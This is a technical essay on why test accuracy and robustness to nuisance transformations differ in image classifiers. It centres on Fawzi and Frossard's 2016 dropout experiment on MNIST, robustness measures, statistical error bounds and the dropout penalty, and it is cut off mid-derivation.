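# Why robustness to nuisance transformations and test accuracy are different properties of an image classifier

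## Test accuracy, nuisance transformations and the ways to measure robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "golf ball" or the digit "7". Researchers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of pictures not used in training that it labels correctly. They can also judge it by its robustness, which is whether the label stays right when someone tilts the picture, slides it sideways or photographs the same object from a slightly different spot. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (2016), Fawzi and Frossard concluded that test accuracy and robustness capture "two different properties of the classifier". They had found that a training technique called dropout cut the test error of their digit classifiers but left robustness almost unchanged. Testing their conclusion requires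 exact definitions of both properties, and robustness has several.

### What test accuracy estimates

The training procedure for a modern image classifier adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network's labels match those that people gave to a large collection of pictures, the training set. A network with enough weights can memorise those pictures, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled pictures, the test set, and count how many the trained network gets right.

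The standard small example is MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, where the task is to name the digit. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) puts the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, which is why the field regards MNIST as essentially solved.

For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the measured test accuracy is

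$$\hat{A}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Few people care about those particular $n$ images. The number matters as an estimate of

$$A(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) = y],$$

the probability of a correct label on a fresh image from $D$, the data distribution. $D$ stands for whatever process supplied the images and labels, and nobody knows it in full. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who work with errors instead of accuracies, give three conditions for reading the measured figure as the expected one. The test data must be independent of the classifier, which rules out training on them. The test images must be independent draws from one and the same distribution. And there must be enough of them. With 10,000 images, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) puts the measured accuracy within 1.4 percentage points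 of the true one at least 95% of the time, whatever the classifier; near 99% accuracy the usual margin is closer to 0.2 points.

The training images usually come from $D$ too. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Generalization*, calls this a strong assumption, but one that learning theory needs to get started. The assumption also limits what the result covers. If the people who assembled the data straightened and centred every digit, then $A(f)$ is the accuracy on straight, centred digits, and a larger test set from the same source only estimates that accuracy more precisely.

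### Transformations that leave the label alone

A nuisance transformation is a change to an image that leaves its correct label the same. Fawzi and Frossard include changes of lighting and objects that block part of the view, but geometric changes are the easiest to write down. Let $T_\theta x$ be the image $x$ after a transformation with parameters $\theta$. For a tilted digit, $\theta$ is one number, the angle. Rotation combined with shifting needs three: an angle $\varphi$ and two offsets $a$ and $b$. In the version that Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, use, the pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, moves to

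$$u' = u\cos\varphi - v\sin\varphi + a, \qquad v' = u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi + b.$$

Rotating an image moves most pixels to points between grid positions, so the program has to interpolate. The rotation also leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues fill with black. The fill would not be noticeable in an image of a white digit on a black background.

When a camera turns by a tiny angle, a strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024) reproduce this in *Lost in Translation* by cropping a 224-by-224-pixel window from a 256-by-256 image and moving the window by one pixel. Many earlier papers instead used a cyclic shift, in which the column of pixels that falls off the right edge reappears on the left, something no camera does. Both operations are called a "one-pixel shift", but a classifier that is immune to the cyclic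 version can still fail on the realistic one.

Whether a transformation counts as a nuisance depends on the task and on the size of the transformation. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a dog photograph, which still shows a dog when mirrored. Mirroring a digit, however, often produces a shape that is not a digit. Rotation is a nuisance for digits only up to some angle. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, and *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) adds that a 1 turned by 90 degrees becomes the Chinese character for "one". *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) lists 2 and 5 as another pair that rotation makes hard to tell apart.

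Total invariance to rotation would be a defect in a digit classifier. *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks* (2017) points out that a classifier with the same output at every angle from 0 to 360 degrees fails the task, so the designer has to choose the range of angles over which the output should stay constant. The alternative is to change the task. Kvinge and colleagues rotate digits through the full circle but use only the classes 0 to 8, so an upside-down 6 can't be confused with a 9.

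A range is not enough for some purposes, because it doesn't show that a tilt of 3 degrees is far more common in real handwriting than a tilt of 30. The nuisance distribution, $p(\theta)$, assigns a probability to each possible transformation. It may come from data on how people write or hold cameras, but more often the person who designs the test chooses it.

### Four measures, worked on one image

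In this invented example, a classifier labels an image of a handwritten 7 rotated to five angles. Like most neural network classifiers, it computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one.

| Rotation | Label returned | Probability assigned to "7" |
|---|---|---|
| −30° | 7 | 0.60 |
| −15° | 7 | 0.95 |
| 0° | 7 | 0.99 |
| +15° | 7 | 0.81 |
| +30° | 2 | 0.15 |

**Average-case robustness** is performance averaged over random transformations. Fawzi and Frossard define it through the probability $p_f(y \mid T_\theta x)$ that the classifier assigns to the correct label of the transformed image:

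$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\big[\,p_f(y \mid T_\theta x)\,\big].$$

To estimate it, one draws images at random, draws transformations for each, and takes the mean. If all five angles are equally likely, the 7 scores 0.70. A simpler variant counts only whether the returned label is right, which gives the accuracy under transformation, $A_T(f) = P[f(T_\theta x) = y]$. By this measure the 7 scores 0.80. If small tilts are more likely, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 down the table, the score rises to 0.90 even though the classifier and the image are the same. An average-case figure therefore means little unless the nuisance distribution is reported with it.

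**Worst-case robustness** needs a range $R$ of transformations but no probabilities. It is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every transformation in the range:

$$W_R(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\,f(T_\theta x) = y \ \text{ for every } \theta \in R\,\big].$$

An image scores 1 only if the classifier gets every transformed version right. The 7 therefore scores 0 over the range from −30 to +30 degrees and, on the angles tried, 1 over the range from −15 to +15. No one can try every angle in a continuous range, so Engstrom and colleagues test a grid of 31 angles and five offsets in each of two directions, or 775 versions of each image. Worst-of-$k$, which takes less computation, draws $k$ transformations at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Both searches can miss failures, but any failure they find is real, so the worst-case accuracies in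 the literature are upper limits on the true values. If $R$ includes leaving the image unchanged, $W_R(f)$ cannot exceed the test accuracy.

**The smallest label-changing transformation** does away with the range as well. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, look for the least change to an image that makes the classifier switch labels:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\theta}\, d(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(T_\theta x) \neq f(x),$$

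where $d(\theta)$ is the distance between the transformation and no transformation at all. They also divide by the overall magnitude of the image's pixel values, so that bright and faint images are comparable. The average over many images is the invariance score, and a higher score means that it takes more to change the label. For rotation alone, $d$ can be the angle, and the table shows that $\Delta$ for the 7 is at most 30 degrees. The switch probably happens somewhere between 15 and 30, though five angles cannot exclude a stray error at 7 degrees. With several kinds of transformation at once, $d$ takes more thought, since there is no obvious exchange rate between degrees and pixels. *Manitest* measures how much the picture's appearance changes along the way, with what mathematicians call a geodesic distance.

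**Consistency** is the probability that a random transformation leaves the label as it was:

$$C(f) = P_{x\sim D,\;\theta\sim p}\,\big[\,f(T_\theta x) = f(x)\,\big].$$

If the angles are equally likely, the 7 scores 0.80, the same as its accuracy under transformation, because the label at 0 degrees is correct. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, instead compares two randomly shifted copies of an image with each other, rather than one copy with the original. Applied to the five angles, that rule gives 0.68, because two random draws are both labeled "7" with probability 16/25 and both labeled "2" with probability 1/25. Alongside ordinary consistency, Shifman and Weiss report a stricter measure that requires the label to stay the same under every allowed shift. They call it adversarial robustness, but other papers use that name for measures that also require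 the label to be correct.

The formulas for average-case and worst-case robustness include the correct label $y$, while $\Delta$ and $C$ compare the classifier's output only with its own earlier output. If the invented classifier had returned "2" for the 7 at all five angles, its consistency on that image would have been perfect and its accuracy under transformation would have been zero.

### Two extreme classifiers

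Two deliberately silly classifiers show how far apart these quantities can lie. Both work on ten digit classes with equal numbers of images. The constant classifier returns "3" for every picture. The upright-only classifier is right on every upright test image and wrong on every rotated copy, however slight the rotation. (It can exist as long as no test image is itself a rotated copy of another.)

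| | Constant classifier | Upright-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy under random rotation | 10% | 0% |
| Worst-case robustness | 10% | 0% |
| Smallest label-changing rotation | none exists | as small as one likes |
| Consistency | 100% | 0% |

High test accuracy therefore does not imply robustness on any of the four measures, and perfect consistency does not imply accuracy. The constant classifier is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy under transformation is no better than guessing, so the two measures need separate names.

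There is a limit to how freely the three probabilities can move. Suppose the label is right before the transformation and the transformation does not change it; then it is right afterwards. In the other direction, a label that is right afterwards was either right before and unchanged, or wrong before and changed. Together these give

$$A + C - 1 \;\le\; A_T \;\le\; 1 - |A - C|.$$

A classifier with 99% test accuracy and 95% consistency must have at least 94% accuracy under the transformations. For the two extreme classifiers, the upper and lower limits on this accuracy coincide, at 10% for one and 0% for the other. The inequality is a reason to report test accuracy and consistency together, because high values of both guarantee high accuracy under the transformations, which test accuracy alone cannot do.

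In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) draw the same distinctions for small changes of any kind. They call a classifier robust at a point if its label is the same everywhere within a distance $r$, and astute if that label is also correct. A classifier's astuteness is the probability that it is astute at a random example. They construct a two-class problem in which the likelier class changes within distance $r$ of every point. The most accurate possible classifier follows these changes, so its astuteness is zero. A classifier that always returns the same class is robust everywhere and has an astuteness of one half. This example is stronger than the silly classifiers above because the best classifier for accuracy is the worst for astuteness. But it is also weaker, because the small moves change the likelier label and so are not nuisance transformations.

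Like the constant classifier, a real network can be invariant without being accurate. Kvinge and colleagues warn against assuming that invariance goes with performance, because an untrained network with random weights can be more invariant than a trained one.

### Regularisers, dropout and data augmentation

Much of the evidence on accuracy and robustness comes from changing how a network is trained and measuring the effect on each. A regulariser is a change to training meant to reduce overfitting, which is a network's tendency to fit patterns peculiar to its training set. In their textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville define regularisation as a change intended to lower error on new inputs but not on the training data. Weight decay, one of the oldest forms, shrinks every weight by a small constant factor at each training step.

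Dropout is a regulariser that sets a new random selection of the network's internal units to zero at each training step. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Dropout* that this stops units from relying too heavily on one another. After training, the network uses all its units with their weights scaled down, which approximates an average over the many thinned networks used during training.

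Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the training images with their labels kept, such as a digit tilted by a few degrees. Unlike dropout, which changes the network during training, it changes the images the network learns from. As in a robustness test, the experimenter has to choose a range and a nuisance distribution. The range has to exclude transformations that change the correct label, such as turning a 6 upside down, because the network would then learn from mislabelled images.

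## The 2016 handwritten-digit experiment with dropout

In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and Frossard's main aim is to propose a way of scoring any classifier's robustness to any nuisance that can be described by a probability distribution. Dropout is only one of three common changes to a digit classifier on which they test the score. They note that test accuracy and robustness are different properties in only a few sentences, next to a table of eight small networks.

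### The transformations and the score

The nuisance in the digit experiment is an affine transformation, which moves the pixel at position $(u, v)$ to

$$u' = \theta_1 u + \theta_2 v + \theta_3, \qquad v' = \theta_4 u + \theta_5 v + \theta_6.$$

The six numbers can represent any combination of shifts, rotations, changes of size, stretching and slanting. Setting them to $\theta_0 = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$ leaves the image unchanged. Fawzi and Frossard draw the six numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve extended to six dimensions) centred on $\theta_0$, so small changes are more likely than large ones.

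The spread of the Gaussian takes more care, because the six parameters are not comparable. Adding 0.3 to $\theta_3$ shifts the digit by a third of a pixel, which nobody would notice, while adding 0.3 to $\theta_2$ slants it visibly. In their supplement Fawzi and Frossard handle this as they had in *Manitest*, by measuring how much the picture itself changes. Near the untouched image they approximate the squared change in appearance by

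$$d(\theta)^2 = (\theta - \theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where the matrix $G$ records how strongly the pixel values respond to each parameter. They then set the covariance of the Gaussian to $(\alpha G)^{-1}$, so a parameter that alters the picture strongly varies little.

Because $G$ comes from the image, each image has its own distribution of transformations. A perfectly circular shape looks the same after any rotation, so a round 0 may turn much further than a 7. A lower $\alpha$ means larger transformations, with the typical change in appearance proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Compared with the mild setting of $\alpha = 100$, the change is 1.4 times as large at the medium setting of 50 and 3.2 times as large at the severe setting of 10. The supplement shows sample digits for the three levels but doesn't give the levels in degrees or pixels, so the results can't be stated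 as, for example, "robust up to 20 degrees".

The score is the average-case robustness $\rho$, or average confidence in the true label. With $M$ random images and $N$ random transformations of each, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}(x_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_f(y_j \mid T_{\theta_{ij}} x_j), \qquad \hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat{\mu}(x_j).$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses random draws to approximate an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Fawzi and Frossard use $N = M = 1000$, or a million transformed digits for each network at each severity.

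### Eight networks on MNIST

All the networks are convolutional, which means that their early layers slide small filters across the image. CNN-1 has one hidden layer and CNN-2 has two. Fawzi and Frossard trained each for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tried three additions:

- Dropout with probability 0.5, only at the last fully connected layer, where every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before.
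- Data augmentation, in which they shifted a random 10% of the training samples by a small amount.
- A spatial transformer, an extra network that computes six affine parameters from the input image and warps the image accordingly before the rest of the network classifies it.

The spatial transformer is meant to undo the distortion. In a later review, *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) explain that such layers learn to locate the object and unwarp it, even though no one specifies the distortion in advance.

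| Network | Score, mild (α = 100) | Score, medium (α = 50) | Score, severe (α = 10) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 1.26% |
| + dropout | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.88% |
| + data augmentation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 1.04% |
| + spatial transformer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.93% |
| CNN-2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 1.16% |
| + dropout | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.68% |
| + data augmentation | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.09% |
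| + spatial transformer | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.79% |

Dropout cut the test error from 1.26% to 0.88% in the smaller network and from 1.16% to 0.68% in the larger one. None of the six robustness scores moved by more than 0.01, and two went down. CNN-2 with dropout is the most accurate of the eight networks, but it ranks sixth for robustness at medium severity.

Adding a second hidden layer to plain CNN-1, which gives plain CNN-2, reduced the test error by only 0.10 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction from dropout, but it raised the scores by 0.04 to 0.07.

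The effect of data augmentation on accuracy depends on whether the plus signs in the table are cumulative, meaning that each row includes the additions above it. Fawzi and Frossard write that augmentation lowered test accuracy while raising robustness. Test error did rise relative to the dropout rows, from 0.88% to 1.04% and from 0.68% to 1.09%, but it fell relative to the plain networks, from 1.26% to 1.04% and from 1.16% to 1.09%. If the table and the text are both right, the rows must therefore be cumulative. The dropout result is the same under either reading, because dropout is the first addition.

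If the results are read as cumulative, augmentation raised the scores by 0.01 to 0.03 at the mild level, 0.05 to 0.08 at the medium level and 0.11 to 0.13 at the severe level. The spatial transformer then added another 0.02 to 0.08 and also lowered the test error. The table therefore includes cases where accuracy and robustness rose together and cases where only one did.

The loss of accuracy from augmentation is probably specific to this set-up. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, trained a two-layer convolutional network on the same digits, with dropout at the fully connected layer. The network's mean error fell from 0.59% to 0.39% when they trained it on randomly placed crops, and to 0.28% when they also rotated and rescaled the digits.

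### The authors' conclusion

Fawzi and Frossard conclude from the dropout rows that robustness and test accuracy are different properties of a classifier. They reason that a test set usually holds "a restricted set of images following the same distribution as the training set", while the robustness score measures the effect of variation that might occur in real use. A change to training can therefore improve performance on the kinds of images in the test set without improving it on images the test set rarely or never contains.

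In the paper, dropout has "barely any effect" on robustness, but in the two-page summary Fawzi and Frossard write that it has "no effect". In the 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues make the stronger general claim that robustness and accuracy are "fundamentally different", but they base it on the definitions and an invented example, not on the dropout result. The example is a task of telling vertical stripes from horizontal ones, in which every pixel of a vertical image is also imperceptibly brighter and every pixel of a horizontal image is imperceptibly darker. A classifier that adds up the brightness makes no errors, but an equally imperceptible change in brightness reverses its answer.

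An example like this shows that one property can change without the other, but it cannot show that this happens in networks people actually train. The dropout experiment provides evidence about such networks because it applied a standard technique in a standard way, and reportedly improved one property without changing the other. How much to trust that result depends on how precise the numbers are.

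### Is the gain in accuracy real?

The test error is the share of images misclassified. For an error rate $e$ on $n$ images, its standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. On the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points at an error rate of 1.26% and 0.09 points at 0.88%. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be 0.15 points, and the gain of 0.38 points would be 2.6 standard errors. For CNN-2, the gain of 0.48 points would be 3.6 standard errors.

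The actual precision is better, because both networks were tested on the same 10,000 digits. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the statistics for tests of language models, and they apply unchanged here. When two models tend to fail on the same items, the random choice of test items affects both scores similarly, so its effect partly cancels in the difference. CNN-1 made 126 errors without dropout and 88 with it. If all 88 were among the 126, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.06 points. If the two sets of errors had nothing in common, it would be the 0.15 points already given. The actual value is somewhere between, but we can't calculate it because the table reports only total errors.

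Wan and colleagues provide an independent check. They trained five networks with dropout and five without, and the mean error on MNIST fell from 0.77% to 0.59%, with standard deviations between runs of about 0.05 and 0.04 points. Their gain is less than half of either gain in the 2016 table, but it is in the same direction. Run-to-run variation that small could hardly produce a difference of 0.38 points, so dropout did improve accuracy.

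### How small an effect on robustness would the table reveal?

The scores run from 0 to 1, and the table rounds them to two decimal places. On the same scale, dropout raised test accuracy by 0.0038 for one network and 0.0048 for the other. If it had raised accuracy on transformed digits by the same number of percentage points as on upright ones, the scores would have looked much as they do. The experiment therefore does not show that dropout helped accuracy more than robustness in absolute terms.

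In relative terms, dropout removed 30% of CNN-1's test errors and 41% of CNN-2's. The last column gives the score each network would have had under transformation if dropout had reduced the gap between its score and 1 by the same proportion.

| Network | Severity | Without dropout | With dropout | If the shortfall had shrunk as the test error did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | mild | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
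| CNN-1 | medium | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CNN-1 | severe | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| CNN-2 | mild | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CNN-2 | medium | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CNN-2 | severe | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Dropout cut the test error by a third, but the reduction in failures on severely tilted and slanted digits was nowhere near a third. At these settings, the scores with dropout are 0.20 and 0.25 below what a proportional improvement would have given. This is the strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion.

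Proportional improvement isn't the only reasonable expectation. Severely distorted digits may be hard for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and Fawzi and Frossard don't report human accuracy on them, so part of the shortfall at $\alpha = 10$ may come from digits that people would also misread. This is less of a concern at the medium setting, because the spatial transformer networks reach 0.90 there. But the gaps at that setting are only 0.06 and 0.08, so the sampling error of the scores matters.

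### The error bound, and a mistake in the theorem

Fawzi and Frossard give a theorem about this sampling error. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate $\hat{\rho}$ lies within $t$ of the true score as long as

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For 95% probability and $M = 1000$ images, this gives $t = 0.043$, so each score in the table is accurate to about ±0.04. The theorem also holds with $NM$ in place of $M$ if the distribution of transformations is the same for every image. With a million transformed digits, the margin would then shrink to ±0.0014, and even a difference of 0.01 would be far outside it.

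The tighter version does not apply to the digit experiment, because the paper's own supplement makes the distribution depend on the image. It also fails in general. For example, a classifier that returns "3" for every picture has a true score of 0.10, and whether it is right depends only on which image is drawn. With one image and a million transformations of it, the estimate is either 0 or 1, and neither is within 0.0014 of 0.10. With 1,000 images and 1,000 transformations of each, the estimate is the share of 3s among the 1,000 images. That share is within 0.0014 of 0.10 only when the sample contains 99, 100 or 101 of them, which happens about one time in eight, whereas the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 95%.

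In one step of the proof, Fawzi and Frossard wrongly treat the $NM$ individual results as independent because the images and the transformations are drawn independently of each other. But a thousand results from the same image are not independent, because if that image is hard to classify, most of them will be low. The averages $\hat{\mu}(x_j)$ for different images are independent, so the bound in $M$ still holds.

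Miller warns against the same mistake in tests of language models, where pooling several answers to one question as if they were separate questions overstates the precision. The size of the problem follows from splitting the variance of the estimate in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\rho}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(x)]}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)]}{NM}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the true average for one image and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance across transformations of that image. Using more transformations shrinks only the second term. At $N = M = 1000$, that term contributes a standard error of at most 0.0005, so practically all the uncertainty comes from the choice of 1,000 images. A tenfold increase in $N$ would have reduced the uncertainty by almost nothing.

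The theorem relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it allows for the worst possible spread. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $\rho$ has a variance of at most $\rho(1-\rho)$, so under the usual normal approximation the margin for each score is ±0.03 or less. For the difference between two networks scored on separate images, the margin is at most about ±0.04. That is small enough to exclude a proportional improvement at medium severity, where the gaps are 0.06 and 0.08, but only narrowly once rounding is taken into account. At mild severity the gaps are about 0.03, so the comparison is largely inconclusive.

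Fawzi and Frossard do not report whether they tested the networks on the same 1,000 images. They probably did, since that is the easiest way to run such a test. If so, the near-zero differences are more precise, for the reason Miller gives about test items, and are better evidence than the bound alone suggests. Either way, "barely any effect" describes the result better than "no effect".

### One training run, one layer, one dataset

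Training also involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the images differ from run to run. Fawzi and Frossard report one figure for each network and no repeated runs. This is probably a minor limitation for test accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, changing only the random seed. The test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but most of that variation came from chance in which images the finite test set contained. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

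Jordan makes an exception, however, for test images that come from a different distribution than the training images. On those, networks from different runs do differ in quality. Transformed digits are such images, so the robustness scores may vary between runs more than the test errors do, and single runs can't show by how much. The agreement across three severities is weaker support than it looks, because all three columns come from the same trained networks, so the experiment contains only two independent comparisons, one for each architecture.

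A weakness of the score is that it mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose one network labels 80% of the transformed images correctly, always with probability 1, and gives the true label probability 0 on the rest. Its score is 0.80. A second network labels 85% correctly, giving the true label an average probability of 0.92 when it is right and 0.12 when it is wrong. Its score is also 0.80, so the score does not reflect the five-point difference in accuracy on transformed images.

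This matters if dropout changes a network's confidence, and there is reason to suspect that it does. Dropout approximates averaging over thinned networks, which can change how extreme the probabilities are. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) plots the probabilities that digit classifiers assign on MNIST. With dropout they were almost all at 0 or 1, while two other regularisers gave a smoother spread. The comparison has no network without a regulariser, so it leaves open whether dropout pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 1 or left them unchanged. Counting correct labels on the transformed digits in the 2016 experiment would have removed the doubt with no extra work.

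The experiment has two further limits in scope. It used dropout only at the last fully connected layer, after the convolutional filters had processed the image, and dropout in earlier layers might act differently. It also used MNIST, where every digit is scaled to fit a 20×20-pixel box, as Wan and colleagues describe it. The training and test images therefore lack much of the size variation that the robustness test introduces, which makes a gap between test accuracy and robustness easier to produce than it would be on photographs with objects at many sizes and positions.

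The result still holds. The gain in accuracy is well supported, and a proportional gain in robustness is very unlikely at the severe setting. But the evidence for a general claim about dropout comes from two pairs of small networks, and the experiment could have missed a modest robustness benefit of 0.02 or 0.03.

### Searching for the transformations that fail

An average of 0.96 gives no hint of which transformations cause the trouble. To find them, Fawzi and Frossard sample from a second distribution, which favours transformations that are both plausible and likely to mislead the classifier:

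$$p(\theta \mid \text{wrong}, x) \;\propto\; \big[1 - p_f(y \mid T_\theta x)\big]\; p(\theta \mid x).$$

The experiment samples transformations with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk from 1953 that visits regions in proportion to their probability under a target distribution. Drawing ordinary transformations and keeping only those that make the classifier fail would be inefficient, because a good classifier would fail on very few of them. At each step, the program draws a nearby transformation from a Gaussian centered on the current one and compares the product on the right-hand side at the two points. If the product is higher at the new point, the walk moves there. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old, and otherwise stays.

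In an invented example, a digit tilted 20 degrees has a relative plausibility of 0.6 and a 10% probability of a wrong label, which multiply to 0.06. At 28 degrees, the plausibility is 0.3 and the probability of a wrong label is 70%, which multiply to 0.21. A proposed step from 20 to 28 degrees is always accepted, while the step back is accepted only 29% of the time (0.06/0.21). The walk therefore spends more time at tilts where the classifier often fails, without getting stuck at any one of them. Because the walk uses only ratios of the products, the unknown constant that would turn the products into probabilities cancels out.

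For CNN-2 with the spatial transformer, the most robust network in the table, the search found mild transformations that changed the predicted label but left the digit easy for a person to read. The network classified transformed versions of one 2 as a 7, an 8 and a 3. The authors chose the printed pictures at random from only the misclassified samples, so the pictures show what kinds of failure exist but not how common they are. They also show that a network with a high average-case score can still fail in many different ways on a single image, which is why worst-case measures exist.

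### Photographs and faces

In the same paper, Fawzi and Frossard apply the score to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks date from 2014 or 2015 and were among the best of their time. For this piecewise transformation, the researchers lay a grid of control points over the photograph and move each point by a random amount, with neighbouring points moving alike, so that the picture bends smoothly. The scores were 0.62 for VGG-CNN-S, 0.67 for GoogLeNet, and 0.68 for both VGG-16 and VGG-19. Fawzi and Frossard take the lower score for VGG-CNN-S, which has the fewest layers, as further evidence that depth improves robustness.

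These numbers are weaker evidence than the digit table. With $M = 200$ images the valid bound is ±0.10, which is wider than the range from 0.62 to 0.68, though comparisons would again be more precise if the scores came from the same images. The paper also gives no score for the undistorted photographs. ImageNet has many classes that resemble each other, and a network may give its correct answer only a modest probability even without distortion, so a score of 0.68 does not mean that the transformation caused a loss of 0.32.

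The last test, which has no score, uses VGG-Face, a face-recognition network from 2015. It blacks out three rectangles in each photograph, using the Metropolis walk to find placements that change the identity the network predicts. Fairly small boxes were enough to make the network identify Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn, and in many cases one of the boxes covered the nose. The distribution over boxes is meant to penalise the number of hidden pixels, but the printed formula hardly does so, since hiding 50,000 pixels lowers the probability by about 1%. A misprint is the most likely explanation. The examples are still real failures, and Fawzi and Frossard point out that an intruder could use such failures to pass as someone else.

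## Why dropout does not act on geometric variation

In the 2016 experiment, dropout cut the test error but hardly changed the robustness scores. A short calculation suggests why. Dropout adds noise to a network's units during training, and on average the noise works like a penalty on the weights. The penalty depends on how strongly the units respond to each training image, but not on how their responses change when the image rotates or shifts.

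### The dropout penalty

The last step of most image classifiers is a weighted sum. Earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_d$, called features, and the score for a label is

$$s = \sum_j w_j h_j.$$

During training, dropout multiplies each feature by a random number $\xi_j$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. The rescaling makes up for the missing features, so $\xi_j$ has a mean of 1. Its variance is $p/(1-p)$. Because the features drop out independently of one another, the noisy score $\tilde{s}$ has

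$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{s}] = s, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2.$$

Srivastava and colleagues give the same mean and variance for the noise, but their $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so they write the variance as $(1-p)/p$ instead of $p/(1-p)$.

Suppose that training tries to bring the score close to a target $y$ and measures the miss by its square. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

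$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \tilde{s})^2\big] = (y - s)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the penalty, which resembles weight decay except that it penalizes a weight more if its feature is large.

Classifiers usually minimise a different loss, but the result is similar. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, study logistic regression, a two-label classifier that converts a single weighted sum into a probability $q$. For training examples $i$ with features $h_{ij}$, they approximate the penalty by

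$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\sum_j w_j^2 h_{ij}^2.$$

The final formula is right, although an earlier line of the paper has a stray factor of ½ in the variance. The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest at $q = 0.5$ and close to zero for confident predictions, so confident predictions reduce the penalty. This is another reason to suspect that dropout alters a network's confidence, which the 2016 robustness score does not separate from accuracy.

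Wager and colleagues point out that the correct labels do not appear in this penalty. Each term uses a training image as it stands, so no term compares an image with a transformed copy.

Dropout's first results on MNIST fit this account. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) started from the best published result for a plain network, 160 errors on the 10,000 test digits. Dropping half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. They used no transformed training images and no convolutional filters. In a plain network every first-layer unit takes input from every pixel, so training would work equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. After that shuffle, a rotated digit would not be recognisable as a rotation of the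 original. Dropout's benefit in these experiments therefore did not depend on built-in knowledge of how images rotate or shift.

Experiments with different amounts of training data support the same conclusion. Srivastava and colleagues trained one network on between 100 and 50,000 digits, with and without dropout. Dropout gave no improvement at 100 or 500 digits. With more data the gain grew and then shrank, probably because overfitting matters less in a large training set. More digits from the same source would therefore give much of the same benefit as dropout, but they would include hardly any strongly tilted digits if the source has hardly any.

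### The penalty from training on transformed copies

Data augmentation leads to a different formula. Let $s(\theta)$ be the score after a small transformation $\theta$, such as a rotation by a random angle with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For small angles,

$$s(\theta) \approx s + \theta s' + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 s'',$$

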